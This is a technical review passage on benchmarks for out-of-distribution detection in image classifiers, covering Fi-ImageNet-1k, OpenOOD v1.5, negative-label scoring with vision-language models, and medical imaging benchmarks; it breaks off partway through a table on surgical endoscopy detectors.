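A system's owner who wants warnings about both new classes and changes in image style still needs to tell them apart, because a new class needs labelled examples and a dirty lens needs cleaning. A single novelty score does not separate the two. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* presents ImageNet-FS-X, a test that varies class and style separately. It adds restyled images to both the familiar and the novel classes, so a cartoon is no more likely than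 a photograph to belong to a novel class.

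## Fi-ImageNet-1k: a test built from ImageNet's own labelling errors

ImageNet-OOD takes its novel images from the larger collection around ImageNet-1k. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-1k's own validation set, which normally supplies a test's familiar images. Some of its 50,000 images have had the wrong label from the start, and several hundred show nothing from the 1,000 classes. On these images, the best detector for the classifier EVA02-L has an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

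### Sorting the rejected images

The candidates came from ReImageNet, a new annotation of the whole validation set. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around every object that a person would notice immediately and labelled each one (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*). They could not assign 2,597 images to any class. They marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and were unsure about the other 2,123, partly because they had been told to prefer "not sure" whenever any doubt remained.

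Two people who knew the class list then reviewed each of the 2,597 images independently. For each image, they had a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of familiar classes the image might belong to. When they disagreed, a third person joined them, and all three had to agree. An image counted as novel only if the reviewers could name what it showed and saw no familiar object anywhere in it.

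They accepted 655 images as novel, covering 522 classes. Another 962 contained a familiar object, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 655 accepted images, 358 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The rest are more loosely related to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

Some of the 655 images may still contain familiar objects, since even careful people often disagree. The reviewers found familiar objects in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside every class. But a few remaining mistakes would not change the result much. If 10% of the 655 were familiar and the detector accepted 95% of those, its FPR95 on the others would still be about 62%.

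Leaving out the 980 ambiguous images probably makes detectors look better. A deployed system also receives unclear pictures of familiar things. If a detector rejected many of them, they would count toward the 5% of familiar images that it may reject, and the threshold would have to drop.

### Scores across fifteen test sets

For each set and measure, the table gives the best result for EVA02-L among 21 detectors. The last column gives the lower end of the range for a perfect detector, extending the earlier calculation based on the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

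| Test set | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% | 2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% | 5% |
| 360 open-set classes | 11.9% | 97.0% | 26% |
| COOD | 13.8% | 96.6% | 36% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 95.8% | 19% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 94.1% | 24% |
| Places | 25.3% | 94.6% | 57% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 30.0% | 92.1% | 51% |
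| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 33.1% | 92.7% | 40% |
| Species | 40.2% | 88.4% | 54% |
| IN-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% | 30% |
| Clean images from the eleven sets above | 12.2% | 97.4% | near 0% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% | near 0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% | near 0% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% | near 0% |

The iNaturalist plant benchmark is saturated. Seven of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested score between 0.8% and 1.7% on it, and the eighth, the old ResNet-50, does worse. OpenImage-O is close to saturation, although the same seven networks still score between 5.5% and 10.0%.

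Most of the other older sets have a different problem. On nine of the eleven, the best detector has a lower FPR95 than a perfect detector would, and on six of those the difference is too large for sampling error in the audit to explain. A lower FPR95 on those six no longer shows that a detector is better at finding new classes. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD still have room for improvement, although an AUROC above 96% makes them look nearly solved.

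All these figures are optimistic because they come from picking the best of 21 detectors for each set, which requires the test answers. Seven detectors have the best FPR95 somewhere in the table, but an operator has to choose one in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues also compare the sets using one fixed detector, relative Mahalanobis++, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole. With it, the FPR95 on the hardest older set is about 53% instead of 48.2%.

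The choice matters less on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Eleven of the 21 detectors score between 65.0% and 67.9% with EVA02-L, and the margin of sampling error for 655 images is almost four points.

ImageNet-OOD left open whether newer detectors still beat MSP when the novel images come from ImageNet, and the full results help answer this. Relative Mahalanobis++ has a lower FPR95 than MSP on all eight networks, averaging 70.3% against MSP's 78.4%, and its average AUROC is 5.6 points higher. A difference in image source cannot explain this lead, so at least part of the progress since MSP is real. The progress does not extend to every newer method, since ASH-S, a variant of the same method as ASH-B, accepts at least 94% of the novel images on five of the eight networks, about as many as random scores would.

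### Why AUROC and FPR95 disagree

By AUROC, Fi-ImageNet-1k is slightly easier than IN-1K-OOD (84.2% against 83.3%). By FPR95, it is much harder (65.0% against 48.2%).

On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Relative Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 65.0%. The AUROC means that a novel image outscores 15.8% of familiar images on average. The FPR95 means that 65.0% of novel images score above the acceptance threshold, regardless of how far above it they score. Together, these figures imply that the accepted novel images outscore, on average, between 22% and 24% of familiar images. Many novel images therefore pass, but on average they look less familiar than most real members of the training classes.

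On IN-1K-OOD, the detector with the 48.2% false-positive rate has an AUROC of at most 83.3%. The novel images it wrongly accepts must therefore score higher, on average, than at least 29% of familiar images. Fewer novel images are accepted, but those that are get higher familiarity scores.

Contamination accounts for part of this, since about a third of IN-1K-OOD's images contain familiar objects. On the 235 images left after cleaning, the best AUROC rises to 91.3% and the best FPR95 falls to 35.7%. Fi-ImageNet-1k is then harder by both measures, so the near tie in AUROC came from comparing a clean test with a contaminated one.

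### Detection with lists of outside labels

Vision-language models such as CLIP allow another kind of detector. They place images and texts in one feature space, so a detector can compare an image with the names of the familiar classes and also with a list of names from outside. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced a score of this kind called NegLabel. With $h$ for the image's features, $t_c$ for those of the familiar names and $u_m$ for those of the outside names, all scaled to length one, it is

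$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{h\cdot t_c/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{h\cdot t_c/\tau} + \sum_m e^{h\cdot u_m/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the score. Suppose a photograph of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.32 to "tayra", and all other names contribute negligibly. If "tayra" is on the outside list, the score is $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, and the detector flags the image. Without that name, the score is close to 1.

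Jiang and colleagues took their outside names from WordNet and kept the 10,000 least similar to the familiar classes. With a standard CLIP model, these names gave an average FPR95 of 25.4% across four older test sets, and 1.9% on one of them, iNaturalist. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, a similar list and a CLIP model of the same size give an FPR95 of 80.2%. A list of names chosen for being unlike every familiar class is unlikely to include animals that resemble one, such as the tayra.

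Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each familiar class, which produced about 19,600 names. They compared this list with several others on eight vision-language models. SigLIP2-g had the lowest FPR95 with this list.

| Outside names | Average FPR95 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 distant names from WordNet | 74.6% | 68.9% |
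| 500 names from EOE, an earlier generated-list method | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Generated neighbours | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Generated neighbours and WordNet | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The 522 true names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The 51% is also somewhat optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues wrote the request for neighbours with near misses in mind and chose the WordNet list's size using the test itself. The generated list also works poorly on more distant inputs. On the iNaturalist plants, its average FPR95 is 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for WordNet. An operator who doesn't know what kind of input to expect can't tell which list to use. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one response, AdaNeg, which adapts to likely novel images as they appear during testing.

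### Whether the list is the limit

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the drop to 6.0% that the models' features are good enough and that the outside list holds detection back. The result with the true names does show that the features contain the needed information, because a model that couldn't distinguish a tayra from a weasel would gain little from the word "tayra".

But supplying the true names changes the task, because the model then only has to sort images among 1,522 named classes, much as CLIP did when Fort and colleagues gave it the names of CIFAR-10's classes. The true list is also far shorter than the generated one. A list long enough to cover anything that might appear would contain many names that familiar images match by accident. In the example, an image of a weasel that matched "weasel" and "tayra" equally well would score only 0.5.

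Other experiments confirm that long lists of names worsen performance. Jiang and colleagues found that going from 10,000 to 50,000 names raised the average FPR95 from 25.4% to 31.7%. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that adding related WordNet classes to the names a model could choose from worsened both its classification and its rejection of unknown objects. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, adding 20,000 WordNet names to the generated neighbours raised the average FPR95 from 58.6% to 62.8%.

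These penalties are small beside the 45-point gap between the generated and the true names, so missing names probably explain much of the gap. But switching to the true names changes both the coverage and the length of the list, so the evidence can't separate the two causes. A better test would add the 522 true names to the full generated list. If FPR95 stayed near 6%, the missing-names explanation would hold. If it rose to 30% or 40%, it would mean the models also have trouble choosing among many similar names.

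### Difficulty by selection

Rozumnyi and colleagues present the origin of their images as a guarantee of difficulty, since people accepted each one as a member of a familiar class when ImageNet was compiled. That origin is also the main reason not to read much into the 65.0%. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and they should be harder to detect as novel than a random picture of something new.

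*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ReImageNet's labels to measure how strongly selecting images that models get wrong can shape a test. Among the validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. A human check can undo this effect. In ImageNet-A, whose difficult photographs people checked after models failed on them, an annotator found wrong labels in only 10% of the images that could be judged. The reviewers of Fi-ImageNet-1k made a similar check, which makes the labels more trustworthy but does not make the images typical.

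How the images were selected probably matters more here than the removal of clues about their source. ImageNet-OOD's images also come from ImageNet's collection, but they were not selected for having been mistaken by people for something familiar, and EVA02-L reaches 18.8% on them. The comparison is imperfect because animals make up 58% of the new set and ImageNet-OOD has none.

Close relatives account for only part of the difficulty. With the vision-language version of MSP, the average FPR95 is 83.1% on the 358 close relatives and 75.6% on the other images, still well above the 60.9% on NINCO. The same score does even worse on IN-1K-OOD, at 82.0%, so which test is hardest depends on the kind of detector.

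ImageNet's training set probably contains similar mistakes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) notes that the same procedure produced the training and validation sets. If the training set had the same 1.3% share, about 17,000 of its 1.28 million images would show something outside the 1,000 classes. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" would be following its training when it accepted another tayra. That the training set has these errors is an inference, because Volkov and colleagues reannotated only the validation set. They make no claims about the training set and point to differences between the two.

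Consistent with the inference, they found that correcting the labels raised the measured accuracy of three general multimodal models by 5 to 6 points, but that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, by only 0.05. EVA-02 may have learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits, including its errors. But this can't fully explain the poor detection scores, because the vision-language models had no training specific to ImageNet, and the best of them still accepted 71.8% of the novel images without outside names.

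Retraining a classifier without the mislabelled images would show how much they matter. No reply to the benchmark seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Guo's study, the closest later work, does not test novelty detectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues planned to release the images only after their paper was accepted, which may have delayed outside tests.

The 65.0% figure is directly relevant to anyone who collects photographs by search and has people confirm the labels, because the errors those people miss will resemble the ones in Fi-ImageNet-1k. NINCO is probably a better guide for a camera that photographs unfamiliar furniture or food. If one in ten novel inputs were as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest were like NINCO's, the same classifier would miss about 22% of all novel inputs.

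## OpenOOD v1.5: whether gains on one test set carry over to another

With CIFAR-10 classifiers, the detector ASH scores about four AUROC points above MSP in one paper and twelve points below it in another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, reported 96.6% for ASH and 92.5% for MSP. Zhang and colleagues reported 78.5% for ASH and 90.7% for MSP on the far-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5. The two teams used different networks and test sets. One of the six sets in the first comparison was the shrunken version of LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues left out because the resizing was faulty.

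Such conflicts were hard to resolve because few papers used the same test. Zhang and colleagues compared the settings of more than 100 recent papers from major conferences and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some developers had also trained or tuned their detectors on novel images from the test.

Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD v1.5 in June 2023 and published the paper in a journal in October 2024. Its public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online with the release. The benchmark evaluates 40 methods using the same code and test sets.

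| Familiar classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Novel images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |
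| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them, so some performance gap between the two groups is built in. The size of the gap is still informative, and so is whether newer methods narrow it.

### How the rankings change

No method performed best on all four benchmarks. The table gives AUROC on the near and far sets for some detectors that work on an already trained network. The network is a ResNet-18 in the first two columns and a ResNet-50 in the third.

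| Detector | CIFAR-10 | 200 ImageNet classes | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| ODIN | 82.9 / 88.0 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 74.8 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On the near sets, ASH ranks sixteenth of 20 such detectors for CIFAR-10 but first of 19 for ImageNet-1k, while the nearest-neighbour score drops from first to fifteenth. The larger network used for ImageNet-1k can't explain all of this reversal, because ASH already recovers most of its deficit on the 200 ImageNet classes, where the network is still a ResNet-18.

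In its original paper, ODIN led MSP by almost four points of AUROC. In the common test with CIFAR-10, it trails MSP on both groups of test sets. The network, the test images and the images used for tuning all differed between the two tests, so the table doesn't show which of them produced the original lead.

Zhang and colleagues found that near and far scores on ImageNet-1k rise roughly together, but that progress is slower on the near sets. They suggest that the slower progress is partly because researchers had mostly developed their methods on far sets. Their table supports the claim of slower progress better than the claim that the scores rise together. Of the 18 detectors compared with MSP on ImageNet-1k, 14 beat it on the far sets but only six on the near sets. With 200 classes instead of 1,000, ten of 19 beat it on the far sets, but only temperature scaling, which divides the logits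 by a constant before softmax, beat it on the near sets.

Because a shared test also means shared code, a weak implementation affects everyone's comparisons. GRAM, a 2020 detector that looks for unusual correlations among features in several layers, ranked sixteenth of 19 on the near sets for ImageNet-1k. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of the software whose version of GRAM follows the original method. In their tests, GRAM was among the strongest and steadiest detectors. Those tests also included easier images, so the code may not account for the whole difference.

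### What an average conceals

Xu and colleagues introduced SCALE, which had the best scores of the nine detectors they compared on ImageNet-1k. It multiplies an image's features $h$ by a factor that depends on how evenly the activations are spread:

$$h' = e^{r}h, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top 15\%}} h_j}$$

The detector then computes the energy score as usual. Suppose there are four activations and the top quarter, here the largest one, counts as "top". Activations of 4, 3, 3 and 2 give $r = 12/4 = 3$, so SCALE multiplies them by about 20. Activations of 8, 2, 1 and 1 have the same sum but give $r = 1.5$, so SCALE multiplies them by only about 4.5. In a ResNet, familiar images tend to have more even activations, so their energy scores rise more.

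The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50. The last column averages the two near and three far sets with equal weight.

| Detector | Near | Far | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.7% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| ASH | 62.0% | 16.9% | 34.9% |
| SCALE | 59.8% | 16.5% | 33.8% |

The last column alone would show FPR95 falling from 57% to 34%. About 90% of that improvement comes from the three far sets, while FPR95 on the near sets falls by only six points. Retraining helps a little more. Near-set FPR95 was 55.7% after ten extra epochs with ISH, a training method from the same paper, compared with 59.3% after ten extra epochs of ordinary training.

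The benchmark counts novel images as positive, so SCALE's 59.8% probably means that catching 95% of near-OOD images requires flagging about 60% of familiar ones. However, Xu and colleagues describe familiar (ID) images as positive.

Contamination accounts for part of the gap between SCALE's near score (81.4%) and its far score (96.5%). In the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, 41.6% of SSB-hard images contained familiar objects. If a perfect detector scored those like any other familiar image, its AUROC would be 50% on them and 100% on the rest, or 79% overall. Even with 100% on NINCO, its near average would be only about 90%. The same calculation gives about 95% for the far sets, slightly below SCALE's actual score. Contamination could therefore explain about five of the 15 points.

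The effect on FPR95 is larger. To flag 95% of SSB-hard, a perfect detector would have to flag 88% of the images with familiar objects, and therefore also 88% of ordinary familiar images. Its average FPR95 on the near-OOD sets would be 44%, so SCALE's 59.8% is closer to the attainable minimum than it looks. These limits depend on the audit's strict rule for familiar objects.

*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a score called VNS and compares it with 11 others on a different network, the small transformer Swin-T. The table shows FPR95 for five of them.

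| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% | 60.9% | 49.3% | 57.9% |
| SCALE | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.8% | 91.3% | 87.9% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4% | 59.3% | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.6% | 51.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 84.1% | 51.1% | 12.1% | 40.7% | 29.6% | 43.5% |
| VNS | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% | 42.9% | 25.7% | 39.2% |

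SCALE does far worse than MSP here. Its formula relies on activations never being negative, as in a ResNet. A transformer's features can be negative, which may explain the poor result.

Seven of the 11 other methods beat MSP on average, but five of those seven do worse than MSP on SSB-hard. Four of those five beat MSP on NINCO, which is cleaner. VNS beats MSP on every test set, and the "near" NINCO is no harder for it than the "far" Textures. On this network, much of the near/far gap exists because SSB-hard is harder than the other test sets.

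### Familiar classes in new styles

In an ordinary test, all the familiar images are clean photographs. Full-spectrum detection adds altered images of the same classes, which the detector must still accept. For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues used the renditions in ImageNet-R, 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, and the rebuilt test set ImageNet-V2.

The altered images lowered most near-OOD scores and again changed the methods' ranking. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, went from three points behind MSP to two points ahead, at 62.7% against 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier with groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

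The overall AUROC understates the drop on altered images because it is a weighted average over 45,000 unaltered familiar images and about 50,000 altered ones. For MSP's overall AUROC to fall to 60.8%, its AUROC on the altered images alone must be about 47%. This means that MSP rated altered images as more novel than images of new classes slightly more than half the time.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% on the mixture of original and altered images, which implies about 35% on the altered ones. Many of the low scores may therefore have been useful warnings that the classifier was wrong, though the full-spectrum test counts every such rejection as an error.

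Training on more varied images helped. AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each training image, raised the full-spectrum near score by 2.4 points for MSP and by 8.5 points for SHE, which compares an image's features with a template for each class. But when Li and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy on images of familiar classes that were corrupted or came from other sources fell by more than 10%.

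### Who chooses the settings

Most of these detectors have at least one setting to choose. Xu and colleagues used validation images to choose 15% for SCALE's setting. Raising it to 30% increased FPR95 from 59.8% to 61.7% on the near-OOD sets and from 16.5% to 22.2% on the far-OOD sets. Tuning on far-OOD images can therefore produce a gain that barely appears on near-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues use different classes for tuning and testing, but some of the tuning and test images come from the same source. The ImageNet tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies a far test set, and the CIFAR tuning images come from TinyImageNet, which also supplies a near test set. Settings chosen on these images may suit those two test sets better than inputs from elsewhere. Lee and Kang's results suggest that this effect is small for detectors with a single constant.

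Default settings introduce a different bias. According to Krumpl and colleagues, developers typically choose them for a network trained with the standard recipe, so a detector that keeps its defaults can score worse because the network was trained differently. Krumpl and colleagues instead searched for new settings, trying seven percentiles each for SCALE and ASH.

Large differences remained after this retuning. Averaged over 21 detectors and eight test sets, FPR95 was 42.1% for the original ResNet-50 and 62.9% for one trained with a newer TorchVision recipe. The newer network classified images more accurately (80.9% against 76.2%). The recipe blends training images and softens their labels, and Krumpl and colleagues found that this squeezes the features together, so the features of familiar and novel images overlap more.

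Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC by cause. The kind of test set accounted for 34% of it, the match between network and detector for 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. When they left out the near-OOD test sets, the share due to the match rose to about a third. Most detectors do poorly on near-OOD images whatever the network, so including those images makes the match look less important than it is on the other test sets.

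SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, so its lead is not confined to one recipe. But its scores varied widely, and it did best or nearly best on the original network, which researchers usually use to develop and compare detectors. GRAM lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed. For heavily customised networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics.

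### What the features contain

Li and colleagues attribute these results to the classifier itself, although the results could also mean that researchers haven't yet found the right detector. Li and colleagues tested their explanation by supplying answers that a real detector would never have.

An "oracle" linear classifier, trained on labelled examples of both familiar and novel images, still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from the harder novel sets on held-out images. It used features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k. Even with features from ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect.

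Li and colleagues overstate the case by calling the shortfall irreducible. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary in the feature space, whereas the Mahalanobis distance gives curved ones. Mislabelled images in ImageNet also keep any score below 100%. However, the oracle's score could be too high if it learned to recognise the source of the novel examples it was fitted to, as Lee and Kang's classifier did.

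Li and colleagues next measured how much worse the Mahalanobis distance performs because it uses every feature direction. They pooled familiar and novel features, found the directions along which these varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

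A made-up example shows how much the choice of directions matters. If the features of familiar images follow a bell curve in each of 2,048 independent directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar image averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 2048} = 64$. A novel image shifted by three standard deviations in each of five directions adds $5 \times 9 = 45$ on average, which is less than the ordinary variation between familiar images. With only 32 directions, the standard deviation is 8 and the same 45 stands out clearly, but the signal disappears if the 32 don't include those five.

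Li and colleagues found something similar. The 32 directions they chose for ImageNet-OOD on a small vision transformer improved detection on that test but made it significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Choosing the directions required images from the test, so a designer who doesn't know what novel inputs will look like can't know which directions to keep and can't get the ten-point gain in practice.

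Scores based on logits have a different weakness, which is that they can mistake ambiguous images for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They can also mistake novel images for familiar ones. On the "striped" images in Textures they did no better than chance, although some of those images show zebras, which are an ImageNet class.

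Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong things. A feature score measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the classifier's prediction among the known classes is uncertain, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

They found that common remedies also failed to carry over. Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. They also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more similar to porcupines. A diffusion model, which learns to generate images, detected iNaturalist plants fairly well but failed on Textures.

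### Evidence from stronger networks

Better networks do reduce the errors. In Li and colleagues' results, the FPR95 of MSP on ImageNet-OOD falls from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with ViT-G/14. Zhang and colleagues compared three transformers of the same size. The one pretrained with DINOv2 beat the one trained only on ImageNet-1k in every detection test. The third, pretrained with CLIP, was clearly better than the ImageNet-1k model on the far sets but had mixed results on the near sets.

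EVA02-L provides a more direct challenge because its best detector has an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD, higher than the linear oracle could reach with ViT-G/14. The supposedly irreducible error is therefore specific to a particular network. However, the comparison is weaker because 96.2% is the best of 21 results and EVA02-L had probably trained on many of the novel classes. Li and colleagues saw MSP improve sharply on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while accuracy hardly changed.

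The best choice of detector also seems to vary less across newer networks than the OpenOOD rankings suggest. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, on all eight networks. Methods that reshape activations or weights, such as ASH, were the weakest group. Yet none of the 168 combinations of network and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%. The vision-language models did far better when given the true names of the novel classes, which fits Li and colleagues' view that detectors fall short because they lack knowledge of what the novel inputs are.

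Their result on feature directions is harder to answer than the one on the oracle. A larger network can add features that a smaller one lacks, but it doesn't show which ones will matter for an input that nobody has seen. Detectors can still be useful, because unusual features and unsure predictions often accompany new classes, but a score on one kind of novel input is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another.

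The best choice of vision-language model also depends on the test set. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares three such models without further training. PE-Core has an FPR95 of 2.4% and CLIP has 15.0% when the familiar classes are pet breeds and the novel images come from SSB-hard. With handwritten digits as the familiar classes and letters as the novel images, PE-Core's FPR95 rises to 60.8% and CLIP's falls to 10.3%.

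## Medical images, plankton and insects: whether the gains reach the field

*OpenMIBOOD* introduces a set of medical benchmarks and runs the same 24 detectors on them and on ImageNet-1k. SCALE beats MSP by 5.3 points of AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD sets but trails it by 11.2 points on endoscopy videos with unfamiliar instruments. The Mahalanobis distance trails MSP by 20.6 points on the ImageNet sets but beats it by 26.3 on the endoscopy videos. These reversals suggest that standard rankings are a poor guide to practical use, although some of the difference comes from how the medical tests were built. Plankton images produce yet another ranking.

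### How the medical tests define novelty

Gutbrod and colleagues assembled three benchmarks from 14 datasets, each with its own classifier:

| | Cell slides (MIDOG) | Endoscopy (PhaKIR) | Brain scans (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Dividing cell, look-alike, neither | Six surgical instruments, no instrument | Normal cognition, Alzheimer's disease |
| Changed but familiar | Other slide scanners | Medium or heavy smoke | Another MRI scanner, another type of MRI |
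| Near-OOD | Other tumours, from humans and dogs | Other instruments and operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

These benchmarks, unlike the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5, reward detectors for flagging images whose content is familiar but whose appearance has changed. Hospitals often have too little training data to make a classifier reliable on images from a new scanner, so flagging those images may be the best they can do.

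Some of the near-OOD sets contain no new classes, because Gutbrod and colleagues also call a set near-OOD if it differs enough from the training data that the classifier would probably be unreliable. Dividing cells in a dog's tumour, for example, are not a new class, and the CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, with the same diagnoses. Most of the near-OOD sets also come from other hospitals or machines, so a detector can score well on them without recognising anything new in the tissue.

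### The same detectors on ImageNet and in medicine

The table gives each detector's AUROC on near-OOD images relative to MSP, in points. The first row gives MSP's own AUROC.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k | Cell slides | Endoscopy | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| SCALE | +5.3 | −0.2 | −11.2 | +30.8 |
| ASH | +3.6 | +0.1 | −10.0 | +23.0 |
| Max logit | +0.4 | +0.7 | −10.0 | −4.0 |
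| ViM | −3.9 | +6.8 | +31.0 | +44.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | −4.9 | +5.7 | +5.3 | +44.2 |
| Mahalanobis | −20.6 | +7.3 | +26.3 | +42.7 |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | −21.5 | +35.9 | +47.0 | +46.0 |

The last row is the version by Lee and colleagues that combines several layers of the network. ViM, which does well throughout the medical tests, subtracts a penalty from the energy score:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha\,\lVert h^{\perp}(x)\rVert$$

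Here $h^{\perp}(x)$ is the part of an image's features that lies in directions where the training images hardly vary, and $\alpha$ is a constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. An image that the classifier labels confidently can still get a low score if its features point in an unusual direction. A related detector, Residual, uses only the penalty.

Across the 24 detectors, the rank correlation between AUROC on ImageNet's near sets and average AUROC on the medical near sets is −0.47. Three of the four best medical detectors are among the four worst on ImageNet. ImageNet's far sets may be a fairer comparison, since the medical near sets often involve new equipment as well. When the far sets are used for ImageNet, the correlation is −0.06, so a detector's ImageNet rank barely helps predict its medical rank.

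SCALE's average medical lead over MSP across the three benchmarks is 6.5 points, but all of it comes from the brain scans. The average can mislead because it is slightly larger than SCALE's lead on ImageNet, which looks like successful transfer.

The very large leads are also measured against a baseline close to guessing. The medical classifiers had little training data (857 scans for the brain classifier), and their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 74% and 82%. Vaze and colleagues showed that undertraining a classifier can greatly weaken MSP on ordinary photographs, and the same may have happened here. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest instead that medical images vary less than ImageNet's and have fewer classes, which may produce compact features that suit distance-based scores. They leave this explanation for future work.

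Some gains cannot carry over at all when there are only two classes. The top probability is then

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|}}$$

so it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Temperature scaling divides that gap by a constant, which leaves the order of the images unchanged. GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, also depends only on the gap. On ImageNet these two methods beat MSP by 1.1 and 0.8 points, but on the brain scans all three have exactly the same AUROC.

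### An unseen instrument in gallbladder surgery

The endoscopy classifier learned to recognise six instruments, including graspers and clip applicators, from videos of four gallbladder operations at one hospital. The familiar test images are 427 frames from another operation there. Of the near-OOD sets, Cholec80 is closest to what a surgical team might face, because it also shows gallbladder surgery but with instruments that were not in the classifier's training data. EndoSeg15 shows bowel surgery, and EndoSeg18 shows robotic surgery on pigs' kidneys. The table gives AUROC, with the far-OOD polyp images in the last column.

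| Detector | Cholec80 | EndoSeg15 | EndoSeg18 | Polyps |
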